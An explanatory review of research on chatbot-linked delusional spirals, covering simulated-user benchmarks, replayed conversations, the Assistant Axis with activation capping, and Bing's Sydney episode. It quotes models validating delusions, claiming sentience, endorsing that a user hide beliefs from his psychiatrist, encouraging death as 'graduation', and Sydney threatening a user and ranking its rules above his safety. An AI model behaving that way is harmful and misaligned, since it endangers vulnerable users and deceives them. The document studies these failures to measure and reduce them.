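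Researchers have not tested the prediction about isolation well. Morrin and colleagues report that social isolation is common in the histories of people with AI-associated delusions, but say formal estimates of risk factors are not yet available. Dohnány and colleagues cite two studies from OpenAI and MIT that linked heavy chatbot use with loneliness and emotional dependence, neither of which is a delusion.

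Longer conversations should also be more dangerous, since they allow more rounds of the loop and give the chatbot more personal material to use. In the simulations, informed users are an exception because a longer conversation also gives them more evidence that the chatbot is flattering them. In the clearest test so far of the chatbot's side, Nicholls and colleagues found that a longer delusional history made some models' replies worse and others' more protective. The risk therefore depends on whether the chatbot keeps affirming the belief, not on length alone.

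## Experiments with simulated users and replayed conversations

The formal models were built on assumptions about how a chatbot responds to a false belief. To measure these responses, researchers have used simulated users and replayed conversations in place of conversations with vulnerable people. A simulated user is a language model or researcher playing a vulnerable person. In a replayed conversation, a model receives an existing conversation as its own history and writes the next reply. A conversation with a simulated user can escalate because each side responds to the other. A replay can't escalate this way, but it gives every model the same history, which makes the replies easier to compare.

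### Simulated users

In Sam Paech's *Spiral-Bench* (2025), Kimi K2, an open model, plays a curious and suggestible user talking to the model under test. A judge model then reads the transcript and marks nine kinds of behaviour. Four are protective, such as pushing back or suggesting that the user seek help, and five are risky, such as flattery, claims of consciousness and treating a delusion as true.

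The test has 30 conversations of 20 exchanges each, and higher scores mean safer behavior. The Decoder reported that when the test launched, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 each scored above 86, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4.

In *AI Induced Psychosis*, Tim Hua (2025) described a similar test that he developed independently. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play a user with psychosis, but xAI's Grok 4 agreed, so Hua used it to play the user and to grade the replies. It played nine characters who deteriorated on a fixed schedule over 12 messages. One was a divorced data analyst who began with a question about prime numbers and ended by selling her house to fund her research.

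Hua tested eleven models, and DeepSeek-V3 did worst. When a character with frostbite suggested walking into a blizzard, the model told him he was not dying but "upgrading". GPT-4o went along with much of what the characters said, but began to push back towards the end, when they were in obvious danger.

Claude Sonnet 4 did well in Hua's test and badly in Paech's. Hua tried having Kimi K2 play the user in his test, but it made no difference. He suspects the gap came from the characters being played. His had usually lost a job or a marriage and were withdrawing from friends and family, while Paech's were mostly just curious. If he is right, Claude was responding more to signs of distress than to the delusions themselves, and a user who was excited and cheerful, as Brooks seems to have been at first, would get less protection.

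A reply that scores high for pushing back isn't necessarily a good one. Kimi K2 contradicted Hua's characters most forcefully, but the therapy manual he consulted advises against arguing with a patient's delusions and recommends discussing how they affect the person.

### ChatGPT's website and its programming interface

Both tests sent messages to the models through an API, an interface for software developers. The people in the 2025 reports used the ChatGPT app or website, which can add hidden instructions and safety filters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference matters. The team, mainly from Princeton University, included Paech and tried 14 of his opening messages on both GPT-4o and GPT-5, through the API and through the website.

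This produced 56 conversations of 20 exchanges each. For the website, research assistants copied the messages back and forth by hand. Two assistants graded every reply, marking each risky or protective act and rating its strength from 1 to 3. The table shows the total of those ratings for each reply, averaged across replies.

| Version tested in October 2025 | Risky behaviour | Protective behaviour |
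|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, website | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5, website | 2.26 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the website, although OpenAI's documentation presents the API versions as a way to evaluate the models in ChatGPT. GPT-5 behaved worse on the website than through the API, but with only 14 conversations per version, the differences could be due to chance. On the website, GPT-5 showed less than a third as much risky behaviour as GPT-4o.

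These results don't show how ChatGPT behaved when Torres and Brooks used it that May. By October, OpenAI had announced that it might switch sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to a different model, which may be one reason the website did better than the API.

The timing of GPT-4o's replies reveals more about drift. On the website, GPT-4o recommended outside help most often around the fourth exchange and less often after that, whereas GPT-5 recommended it more often as the conversation went on. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o calmed the user for about five exchanges, then "switched and started to escalate rapidly" after about the seventh, so a test that stopped at the fifth would have missed the change.

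The same model name can also refer to models that behave differently. Paech tested the API version of GPT-5 in mid-August, and on the same 14 openings it showed about ten times as much risky behaviour as protective behaviour. By early October it showed more protective than risky behaviour. The August result is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's high launch score, unless that score came from another version OpenAI offered under the GPT-5 name.

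The grading was fairly noisy. The two human graders' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 overall and only 0.09 for harmful advice. But the main comparisons between versions came out the same with either grader's ratings and with GPT-5's.

### How realistic are simulated users?

Kirgis and colleagues reprint the instructions they gave Kimi K2 for simulating a user, which describe a person who is "very trusting of what the chatbot tells you". The simulated user should let itself be led into delusional thinking but shouldn't start it. It must never end the conversation, and must revive it if it stalls. These rules help to show whether the chatbot will introduce delusional ideas, but they exclude users who lose interest, consult a friend or stop for the night.

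In one conversation, the simulated user finally agreed to call a crisis line. It then kept chatting as before while telling GPT-5 that it was in an ambulance, and later that it was in hospital. GPT-5 responded positively and didn't question any of this.

Hua's simulated users get worse on a fixed schedule, whatever the chatbot writes, so the test can't show whether a good reply would have stopped a user's delusions from getting worse.

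Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate their simulated user against real conversations. Because that user has to be trusting, the tests probably make chatbots look more dangerous than they are with most people. But the tests could also miss problems that develop later, since they last only 20 exchanges and some users' logs contain thousands of messages. The measured rates are therefore poor estimates of what happens in real use. Comparisons between models are more useful, although the results for Claude Sonnet 4 show that these can also depend on the simulated user's persona.

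Simulated users are well suited to testing remedies because a change in one reply can affect the rest of the conversation. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) used simulated delusional conversations to measure how well various interventions lowered the rate of delusions, according to Moore and colleagues. Such an experiment can show that a remedy improves a chatbot's replies to a simulated user, but not that it would change a real person's mind.

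### One conversation given to five models

In September 2025, Nicholls and colleagues had a researcher chat with GPT-5 Instant on ChatGPT as "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who felt detached from reality. The team based Lee on published cases and on discussions with psychiatrists who had treated similar patients. They planned his beliefs in advance, but the researcher improvised Lee's messages in response to the chatbot.

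The conversation began with philosophical speculation and lasted 116 turns. By the end, Lee was convinced that the world was a simulation and that he had an administrator's power to edit it. The chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be developing consciousness and was helping him keep a log of the evidence. A long conversation could therefore still draw GPT-5 into a delusion, even though it did much better than GPT-4o in the shorter tests by Kirgis and colleagues a few weeks later.

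The team then tested five other models on 16 new messages from Lee. In some, Lee asked the chatbot to support him in stopping his medication, hiding his beliefs from his psychiatrist or cutting off his family. Twelve of the messages made sense at any stage, so each model answered them three times: with none of the earlier conversation, with its first 50 turns and with all 116. The other four made sense only after the full conversation, so each model answered them once. Each model wrote 40 replies, for a total of 200.

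Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 on several measures, without knowing which model had written them. The risk score averages four of these measures: accepting the delusion as true, adding to it, advising Lee to act on it, and making misleading claims about the AI itself. The safety score averages four others: questioning the delusion, showing concern for Lee, directing him to outside help, and calming the conversation.

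| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change; risk was already 1.65 with no history |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12; safety fell from 0.71 to 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 at 50 turns, then slipped to 2.47 |
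| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 at 50 turns, then levelled off |

The same conversation made GPT-4o and Gemini more dangerous but Claude and GPT-5.2 more protective. Grok's risk score also tended to rise, but the change was not quite statistically significant (p = .052).

The gap between the two safer models and the other three is large enough to be convincing despite the small number of messages. The effect of length is less certain. Nicholls and colleagues point out that the conversation became more extreme as it went on, so their design can't separate the effect of length from that of content. The raters also knew how much history each model had seen, which may have influenced their scores.

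The team collected only one reply to each message. They repeated two of the tests five times each, and the replies were largely consistent. They used the original May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the updates that many people blame for the 2025 cases.

### How the riskier models failed

GPT-4o mostly accepted whatever Lee told it. With no conversation history, it replied that it had no emotions or consciousness, but after the full conversation it called itself "an emergent mind". After 50 turns, it also endorsed Lee hiding his simulation beliefs from his psychiatrist. It added less to the delusion than Grok or Gemini, but confirmation alone may be enough to convince someone who is unsure whether a strange experience is real.

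Grok often added new material, even with no conversation history. When the user feared that his reflection was a separate being, Grok confirmed it and told him to drive an iron nail through the mirror while reciting a psalm backwards. In the reasoning notes it generates before a reply, Grok sometimes mentioned that the user seemed to be role-playing, but it never asked him whether he was. A sincere user could therefore set off this behaviour just by describing what he believed. After the full conversation, Lee described his own death as a kind of graduation, and Grok encouraged him, as it did again in four of the five repeats.

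Gemini often tried to prevent harm while accepting the delusion. It once urged Lee to stay on his medication, but only to protect his ability to record "glitches" in the simulation. It also argued against suicide by appealing to the simulation's supposed rules. Nicholls and colleagues call this "harm reduction within the frame". This approach is weak because Lee's safety then depends on his accepting Gemini's version of the delusion. If he decided that Gemini had misunderstood the simulation, its arguments against suicide would no longer persuade him.

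When the researchers revealed that the conversation had been a test, Gemini replied that it had "actively participated in, reinforced, and systematized the delusions". GPT-4o, told the same thing, defended its performance. Gemini evidently had the relevant clinical knowledge but didn't use it while the story continued, so training a model on more psychiatric material might not be enough.

Flattery was a minor part of these failures. The raters scored praise separately and found little of it in any of the five models and none in several of the most harmful replies. Many of those replies took the simulation for granted and went on from there without openly agreeing with Lee. This is closer to what Jain and colleagues call perspective sycophancy than to agreement sycophancy.

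### How the safer models used the relationship

Claude and GPT-5.2 treated the conversation as evidence about Lee's health. GPT-5.2, for example, reminded Lee that he had called it the only part of reality he was certain of, and described this as a warning sign of over-reliance. Without the earlier conversation, GPT-5.2 was more lenient and sometimes interpreted a delusional claim as a metaphor. A single strange message can have many innocent explanations, which helps explain why GPT-5.2 was safer with more context.

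Both models also had to deal with apparently having encouraged Lee for 116 turns. Claude typically began its reply with words like "Lee, I need to pause here". It then described his experience as a possible symptom, gave up the Anima identity and admitted that it had helped to build the delusion. Finally, it urged him to contact people who could help and assured him that it was not abandoning him. Nicholls and colleagues think the admission matters because Lee might otherwise feel betrayed by the sudden change.

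GPT-5.2 also apologised, but more formally and with many lists. When Lee asked for a letter explaining the simulation to his family, it refused and instead drafted one telling them that he had been questioning reality, was frightened and couldn't cope alone.

Claude sometimes validated Lee's delusions after the full conversation. In one reply it discouraged him from recruiting followers but told him that their log and "our resonance" were real, as Gemini might have done. Its replies also became warmer as the history grew, reaching the highest warmth score in the study. That warmth might make a real user more willing to listen, or more attached to the chatbot. Since Lee was fictional, the study can't show which is more likely, or whether any of these replies would have helped a real user.

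### Replaying real conversations

Moore and colleagues avoided role-play by building DelusionEval from the logs of 18 of the 19 users in their earlier study. It contains 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages each. For every user message in an excerpt, the tested model is given the real conversation up to that point and writes its own reply. That reply isn't carried into the next test, which uses the original chatbot's replies instead, so a model's mistakes can't build on one another and a good reply can't change what the user does next.

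The test covers 16 behaviours, and each has its own set of excerpts. GPT-5.1 acts as the judge and scores replies from 0 to 10, as in the study of the logs, with a cutoff of 5, 7 or 9 depending on the behaviour. A model's result is a simple proportion:

*S* = (replies that show the behaviour) ÷ (all replies scored for it)

For example, if 60 of 500 replies to a set of excerpts endorsed a delusion, the model would score 12%. In earlier checks, GPT-5.1 agreed with the majority of human labellers about 80% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

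The table gives some of the results for models that were available in spring 2026.

| Share of replies that | Original chatbots | GPT-4o, retested | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse a delusion | 85.4% | 36.7% | 1.2% | 12.3% | 32.1% | 62.3% |
| Imply that the chatbot is sentient | 81.1% | 45.4% | 13.9% | 27.3% | 50.2% | 66.2% |
| Express romantic interest | 90.8% | 50.0% | 21.1% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 71.9% |
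| Discourage self-harm | 28.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% | 47.4% | 37.4% | 37.4% |

The first column is a misleading baseline because Moore and colleagues chose excerpts in which the original chatbot clearly showed the behaviour. Its scores were bound to be high on most of them, and almost any new set of replies would look better. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but it endorsed delusions less than half as often when the team retested it. The retest also lacked any memories or hidden instructions that ChatGPT had supplied in the original conversations. The retested GPT-4o is therefore a fairer baseline for the newer models. Compared with it, GPT-5.4 was much safer and Grok 4.20 was worse.

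### Context depth and earlier replies

The team then retested GPT-5.4 with earlier messages from the same conversation placed before each excerpt. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

A reply counts as a failure here if it doesn't discourage self-harm, even if it doesn't encourage it either. None of GPT-5.4's replies in the main test encouraged self-harm. The score also counts every reply in these excerpts, including replies to messages about other subjects, so even a perfectly safe chatbot might not reach zero failures.

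Part of the rise could also reflect a change in which conversations were tested. The team could test a depth of 350 only on excerpts with at least 350 messages before them. The self-harm excerpts came from just six people, and some of their conversations were probably too short.

A longer history could make replies worse in at least two ways. The model might lose track of its safety training as the context grows, or it might copy the earlier chatbot replies, which often contain the behaviour in question. Moore and colleagues tried to separate depth from earlier content with a regression:

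chance of the behaviour = *a* + *b* × (extra messages ÷ 100) + *c* × (share of earlier replies with the behaviour ÷ 0.1)

Here *b* is the effect of 100 extra messages with the share of earlier replies showing the behaviour held constant, and *c* is the effect of raising that share by ten percentage points. Every 100 extra messages raised delusional behaviour by about four points and relationship behaviour, such as professing love, by about six, and lowered discouragement of harm by about four. The effects on sycophancy and on assisting harm were too small to distinguish from zero.

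Moore and colleagues conclude that depth matters in addition to what the chatbot wrote earlier. The regression supports a narrower conclusion, because it holds the share of earlier examples constant but not their number. Suppose one in five earlier replies endorses a delusion. A history with 10 chatbot replies then contains two examples, while one with 185 contains 37. If the number of examples matters, as it does in many-shot jailbreaking, the apparent effect of depth could still come from the chatbot copying its earlier replies. The regression also doesn't control for the user's messages, which may contain plenty of delusional material.

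The experiment does have one advantage over the test with Lee. It keeps the final excerpt the same and lengthens only the text before it, whereas Lee's longer history also ended at a more extreme point.

### Why the two studies may disagree

Both studies found that GPT-4o often endorsed delusions and that newer GPT models rarely did. With a long conversation history, GPT-5.2 Instant became more protective in the study by Nicholls and colleagues, but GPT-5.4 became less protective in DelusionEval.

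The results may conflict less than they appear to, because the studies start at different conversation lengths. GPT-5.2 improved between no history and 50 turns, then levelled off. DelusionEval's shortest histories already contain up to 20 messages, which may be enough for a model to detect a problem. A model could respond more safely as the signs of illness accumulate, then less safely as the conversation continues. Claude's safety score followed this pattern in the Nicholls study, though the decline was modest. Researchers could check this by testing one model at every length from zero to several hundred messages.

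The users' messages also differed greatly. Lee's final messages were long and full of clinical warning signs, such as a wish to stop medication or a belief that the chatbot was sending thoughts into his mind. Real users often write much more ordinary messages. In one DelusionEval excerpt, the user reminded the chatbot of a promise to make it feel things, and GPT-5.4 replied, "You made me feel what it means to be the one who is reset." A request about medication is probably easier for a model to recognise as a safety problem than a reminder like this user's.

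Real histories may also be harder to interpret. The researchers planned Lee's conversation to follow a clear path from depression to delusion. The real logs mix delusions with romance, poetry and everyday life, so a model can more easily mistake them for fiction. One user wanted to travel the world telling people how the chatbot had come into being. In its reasoning, a Qwen model treated the exchange as creative writing in which it could be "alive" through the user's love, and its reply accepted the mission. Grok made a similar mistake with Lee.

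Differences between the models may account for the rest. GPT-5.2 Instant came out in December 2025, and the version of GPT-5.4 that Moore and colleagues tested dates from March 2026. OpenAI may have changed how its models handle long conversations between those dates. The simplest way to find out would be to test both models on both sets of conversations, using the same raters.

For now, DelusionEval is probably the better guide to how GPT models handle long conversations with people already in a delusional spiral, because its users were real and its conversation histories were far more varied. The Nicholls study is better evidence that a model can recover after a bad start. Neither study shows whether a newer model would have ended up in such a conversation on its own, because another chatbot had written most or all of the earlier replies.

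### Memory and ordinary conversations

None of these replays included a memory feature, and Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats so that one test could not affect the next. The best evidence on memory comes from a study of people not selected for having delusions. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 people and tested how models responded with and without those conversations as context.

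Agreement sycophancy usually increased when the models had the context. A short user profile, like those that memory features store, had the largest effect, increasing agreement sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Perspective sycophancy increased only when a model could infer the user's views from the context. These results give some support to Micky Small's belief that ChatGPT's memory contributed to her spiral, although the study measured the models' replies, not what happened to the users.

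In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues asked models the same questions about their views before and after a conversation. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety questions. A conversation can therefore change a model's answers even without a vulnerable user or a delusion. Moral dilemmas are a fairly easy case, though, because reasonable people disagree about them and a good argument might justify a change of answer. The answers alone also can't show whether the model had moved away from its default assistant persona. Determining that requires measuring the model's internal activity.

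## Measurements of persona drift inside models

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, identified a pattern of internal activity that goes with the default assistant persona, then measured it during conversations. This requires access to a model's weights, so they used three models that anyone can download: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They did not test GPT-4o, the model in most of the 2025 cases.

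### From activations to an axis

A language model represents each token of text as a list of several thousand numbers. Dozens of layers (64 in Qwen and 80 in Llama) change these numbers in turn, and the values at a given layer are the token's activations. They encode information about the text so far, and the model uses the final layer's activations to predict the next token.

If each list held only two numbers, a researcher could plot it as a point on graph paper. Replies in a pirate's voice might cluster in one corner and ordinary assistant replies in another. An arrow from the pirate cluster to the assistant cluster would give a direction, and the distance a new reply fell along that direction would be its projection. The same arithmetic works with thousands of numbers.

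Lu and colleagues used 275 roles instead of one pirate. They drew up the list with Claude Sonnet 4, which also wrote five instructions for playing each role. The roles ranged from editor and consultant to jester and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under each instruction, giving 1,200 replies per role. A judge model picked out the replies that really played the role, and the team averaged their activations. They did the same for replies to these questions in the model's normal voice, then subtracted:

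Assistant Axis = average for the default persona − average for all the fully played roles

A reply's activations project higher on this axis when they resemble those of the default persona, and lower when they resemble those of role-play.

The team also used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. They applied it to the roles alone, without labeling which ones were like an assistant. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to jobs such as evaluator and consultant, and the default persona fell near the job end. This direction was similar to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The roles in these models therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant, although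 a different list of roles might have given a somewhat different result.

Part of the axis seems to exist before post-training. When the team pushed versions of Gemma and Llama that had only learned to predict text towards the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and less often mentioned a spiritual or religious purpose. Post-training probably builds the assistant partly from helpful human characters the model had already learned from its training text.

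### Steering and the mystical voice

Researchers steer a model by adding a multiple of some direction to its activations while it writes. Unlike a projection alone, this tests whether the direction affects the model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, distinguishes between locating information in a model and showing that changing it alters the model's behaviour. Steering provides evidence that a direction causes a behaviour, but doesn't reveal the whole mechanism.

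Lu and colleagues told the models to play 50 assistant-like roles, such as economist or debugger, and asked them questions such as "What is your name?" Without steering, Qwen usually answered that it was a language model. When the team steered it away from the assistant persona, it claimed to be a human with an invented past, such as an economist born in São Paulo. With the same steering, Gemma more often took on non-human characters, and Llama took on human and non-human characters about equally.

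Strong steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Llama, playing a planner, called itself Ka'zion and spoke of the "whispers of the cosmos". This sounds a lot like the spiral personas that Lopez found on Reddit. So a model moved far enough from its default might tend towards such a voice whatever the user believes.

That explanation is uncertain. The far end of the axis is an average of the chosen roles, which included an oracle, a ghost and a leviathan, so the choice of roles may have made the average more mystical. Strong steering can also push activations well beyond the values that occur in a normal conversation. And an axis that was there all along wouldn't explain why reports of spiral personas rose suddenly in April 2025.

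### Drift in simulated conversations

The team next measured the models during conversations on four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the philosophy of AI. They wrote five characters for each subject, and the language model Kimi K2 suggested 20 topics for each character. One character was a perfectionist graduate student who used chatbots late at night when a therapist wasn't available. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played the users in separate runs. The conversations lasted up to 15 exchanges, each consisting of a user message and a reply. (The paper calls an exchange a turn.)

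Coding and writing conversations stayed near the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI ended much farther from it. This pattern broadly held for all three models and all three simulated users, though Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks and Llama drifted most in philosophy.

Projections tended to be low when users disclosed painful feelings, asked for writing in a particular voice, or demanded that the model reflect on its own processes or describe its experiences, as in "tell me what the air tastes like when the tokens run out". They tended to be high when users asked practical questions or requested technical explanations or edits.

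These conversations may exaggerate how often drift occurs, because each simulated user was told to try "evoking interesting persona behavior". Models may also drift more in coding conversations than these results suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 newer models on transcripts of long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. It scored the models' replies instead of their activations, and some models continued transcripts they had not written. Still, a coding session can run far beyond 15 exchanges, and Lu and colleagues' conversations were too short to show what happens then.

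Distance from the assistant end isn't harmful in itself. In another test, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from it, but the demon role led to more harmful replies. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely harmful, so a low projection is better understood as a loss of protection than as a sign that the model's replies are already harmful.

### A conversation that became delusional

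One of the paper's case studies closely resembles the 2025 reports. A simulated user discussed AI consciousness with Qwen and came to believe they were developing a new theory of it. Qwen hedged at first, saying it was not aware in the way the user was. The user insisted that something else was happening, and Qwen's projection fell as the conversation went on.

The user then mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen, by then far from the assistant end, replied, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real." When the user raised the family's concern again, Qwen dismissed it and called the user a pioneer of a new kind of mind. ChatGPT had reassured Ms. A in very similar words shortly before her first hospital admission.

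The projection was low when Qwen endorsed the delusion, but one conversation can't show that the two usually occur together. The philosophical subject alone could have lowered the projection, since Lu and colleagues found the same drop in discussions of AI that involved no delusion.

### Does the model carry a drifting state?

"Drift" suggests that each message moves the model a little further from where it was. To test what predicts a model's position, Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages for each model into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They then used regression to predict from each message the next reply's position on the axis and how far that position had changed since the previous reply.

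The latest user message predicted the model's position well, with an R² (the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for) of 0.53 to 0.77 depending on the model. It predicted the change in position poorly, with an R² of 0.10. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on its previous position.

This counts against the simplest version of drift, in which each message shifts the model by an amount that depends on the message's content. If that were happening, the message should have predicted the change. The result fits better with a model that answers each message in whatever voice suits that message. Such a model would appear to drift if the user's messages became stranger, and would return to normal if the user asked for help with a spreadsheet. Torres may have seen something like this, since he kept using ChatGPT for office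 work while it was telling him that he lived in a simulation. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) also found that trait scores taken from a model's activations changed with the specific message or with the persona set by the model's instructions.

However, the two R² values do not rule out a state that builds up. The regression pooled all four subjects, and a message about grief differs greatly from one about a software bug. Because each conversation kept to one subject, the latest message is also strong evidence about all the earlier ones.

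A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose coding conversations stay at 10 on the axis for five replies, while philosophy conversations slide steadily from 6 to 2 because of what was said earlier, and each reply varies at random by about one point. A regression given only each message's subject would predict positions of 10 for coding and 4 for philosophy. Its R² would be about 0.82 for position and 0.11 for change, close to the real results, even though the philosophy conversations were set up to drift.

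Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by analysing each subject separately and checking whether the previous reply's position improves the prediction. Lu and colleagues do not report such a test, but they point out that the user's messages depend on the conversation. Their simulated users read each reply before writing the next message, so an earlier reply could influence a later one through the user. This exchange could produce drift even if the model responded only to the latest message.

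*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that a model stores some of its calculations for each token and uses them when it processes later ones. These stored numbers can contain more than the visible words. For example, when Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, activity representing the final word "rabbit" appeared before it had begun the second line. But if the service moves a conversation to another server, the same model can rebuild nearly identical numbers from the transcript. A model can therefore drift without a lasting mood separate from the text. The drift depends on how strongly the older text affects the next reply.

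Other results show that earlier turns do have an effect. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, the user began by telling Qwen to play a criminal. Several ordinary requests for explanations then brought its projection back into the normal range, but Qwen refused the next harmful request only about half the time. In the replays by Nicholls and colleagues, GPT-4o also became riskier when given more of the conversation history.

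These findings fit together if the latest message largely determines the model's tone, while the earlier conversation still influences what it accepts as true or agrees to do. In that case, the delusional content could still influence the model after it returned to the assistant's usual tone.

### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the assistant end can reduce harmful replies, but Anthropic warns that it may also make a model less capable. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes the activations only when their projection falls below a set level:

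h ← h − v·min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of one, and ⟨*h*,*v*⟩ is the projection of *h* on the axis. Although the method is called a "cap", in this case it keeps the projection from falling below a minimum, τ. Suppose τ is 5. If the projection is 2, then 2 − 5 is −3. The smaller of −3 and 0 is −3, so the formula subtracts −3 times *v*, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, then 7 − 5 is 2. The smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes.

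The team set τ close to the average projection of the models' default replies. They applied the cap at every token in eight of Qwen's layers and 16 of Llama's, because they found that a useful effect required capping several layers at once. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

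The evidence on delusions is much more limited. The team replayed the conversation about AI consciousness with the same user messages and the cap in place. Qwen no longer endorsed the user's theory, discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. This suggests that the change in activations helped to cause the earlier endorsement. A replay can't show, though, how a user would have reacted to the more cautious responses.

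*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that steering is fragile and may suppress visible symptoms without changing the underlying computation. A capped model, for example, could stop sounding like a mystic but still treat a false theory as true.

### Persona vectors and later tests

The Assistant Axis grew out of Anthropic's earlier work on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that each represent a single trait. To find one, researchers prompt a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and subtract the average activations for the replies that suppress the trait from the average for those that show it. Beckmann and Butlin list evil, sycophancy and hallucination as the three main traits studied. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers can use these vectors to monitor a trait or reduce it without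 retraining the model.

A sycophancy vector seems better suited to the 2025 cases than a general measure of distance from the assistant persona, because a chatbot can flatter someone while still sounding like an ordinary assistant. But Beckmann and Butlin note that persona vectors shift together when developers train a model further, so a change in one score may partly reflect another trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) treats the vectors as a useful summary of what a model represents, not a full account of the mechanism.

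The best replication so far covers only part of Lu and colleagues' work. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the English axis in Qwen 3 32B with 30 of the original roles and 50 of the original questions. Their axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about as close as two of their own runs were to each other. A small sample of the original list therefore gives nearly the same direction, at least in this model, but the result doesn't show what a different list would give. They did not repeat the simulated conversations, so they did not test the R² finding.

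Lu and colleagues also built the axis in 30 other languages, where its similarity to the English version ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. In all 30, the model's normal replies fell below the minimum they had set for English. Applying the English minimum to every language would therefore alter normal replies in these languages, even when the model had not drifted.

A more basic objection is to the use of a straight line. *PersonaManifold* (2026) argues that models represent personas in a curved space, where the straight path between two characters can pass through points that match neither. In the study, steering a model halfway along a straight line from a gentle paediatrician to a combative lawyer produced a reply that offered to "both appreciate and challenge" a colleague's criticism. Lu and colleagues accept that treating the assistant persona as a single straight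 direction is probably flawed. The axis can still be a useful measure, but two replies with the same projection onto it may differ in ways that matter to a vulnerable user.

### From open models to deployed chatbots

All three models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and none used step-by-step reasoning in these tests. The simulated conversations had no memory feature or hidden product instructions, and the longest had about 30 messages, far fewer than the longest in real users' logs. Chatbots such as ChatGPT may have a similar axis, but these results don't show where their replies would fall on it or how quickly they would drift.

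The study also did not establish that the axis tracks the endorsement of delusions. It might work well for a chatbot that claims to be awakening but poorly for a case like that of Brooks, whose conversations with ChatGPT were full of mathematics and computer code. Technical questions kept the open models near the assistant end of the axis, so a chatbot could endorse a worthless theory about encryption while its projection looked normal.

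Researchers could use DelusionEval to check whether the projection tracks delusion endorsement. They could run the three open models on its excerpts from real conversations and record each reply's projection onto the axis alongside its score for endorsing a delusion. They would need to compare replies on the same subject, because discussing philosophy lowers the projection by itself. If replies that endorsed a delusion were no further from the assistant end than replies that questioned it, the axis would be a poor warning sign for delusional spirals, even if it measured the model's persona well.

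## Whether the drift is the same failure as Bing's Sydney

Two years before the 2025 reports, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine became the best-known example of a chatbot leaving its default assistant persona. Microsoft opened Bing's chat mode to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. The chatbot ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and could search the web before it replied. Microsoft's hidden instructions called it by the code name Sydney and told it not to reveal that name. Within days, testers were sharing screenshots of replies in which the chatbot insulted them, threatened them or lamented being a search engine.

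### The hostile replies and the Roose conversation

Simon Willison collected several of these exchanges in *Bing* (2023). In one, a user asked where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. Bing replied that the film, which had been released two months earlier, had not come out yet. When the user objected, Bing insisted that the year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone might have a virus. It later wrote, "You have not been a good user," and offered the user a button for admitting the mistake.

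Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich who had published the hidden instructions, asked Bing for its honest opinion of him. Bing searched the web, found his posts and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety". It added that its rules were more important than not harming him. Another user asked Bing to recall their previous session. Bing said it stored every conversation but produced only an empty box. When the user asked how this felt, it described itself as sad and scared. Willison had only screenshots as evidence, but thought they were genuine because they resembled one another and matched the experience of a journalist he trusted.

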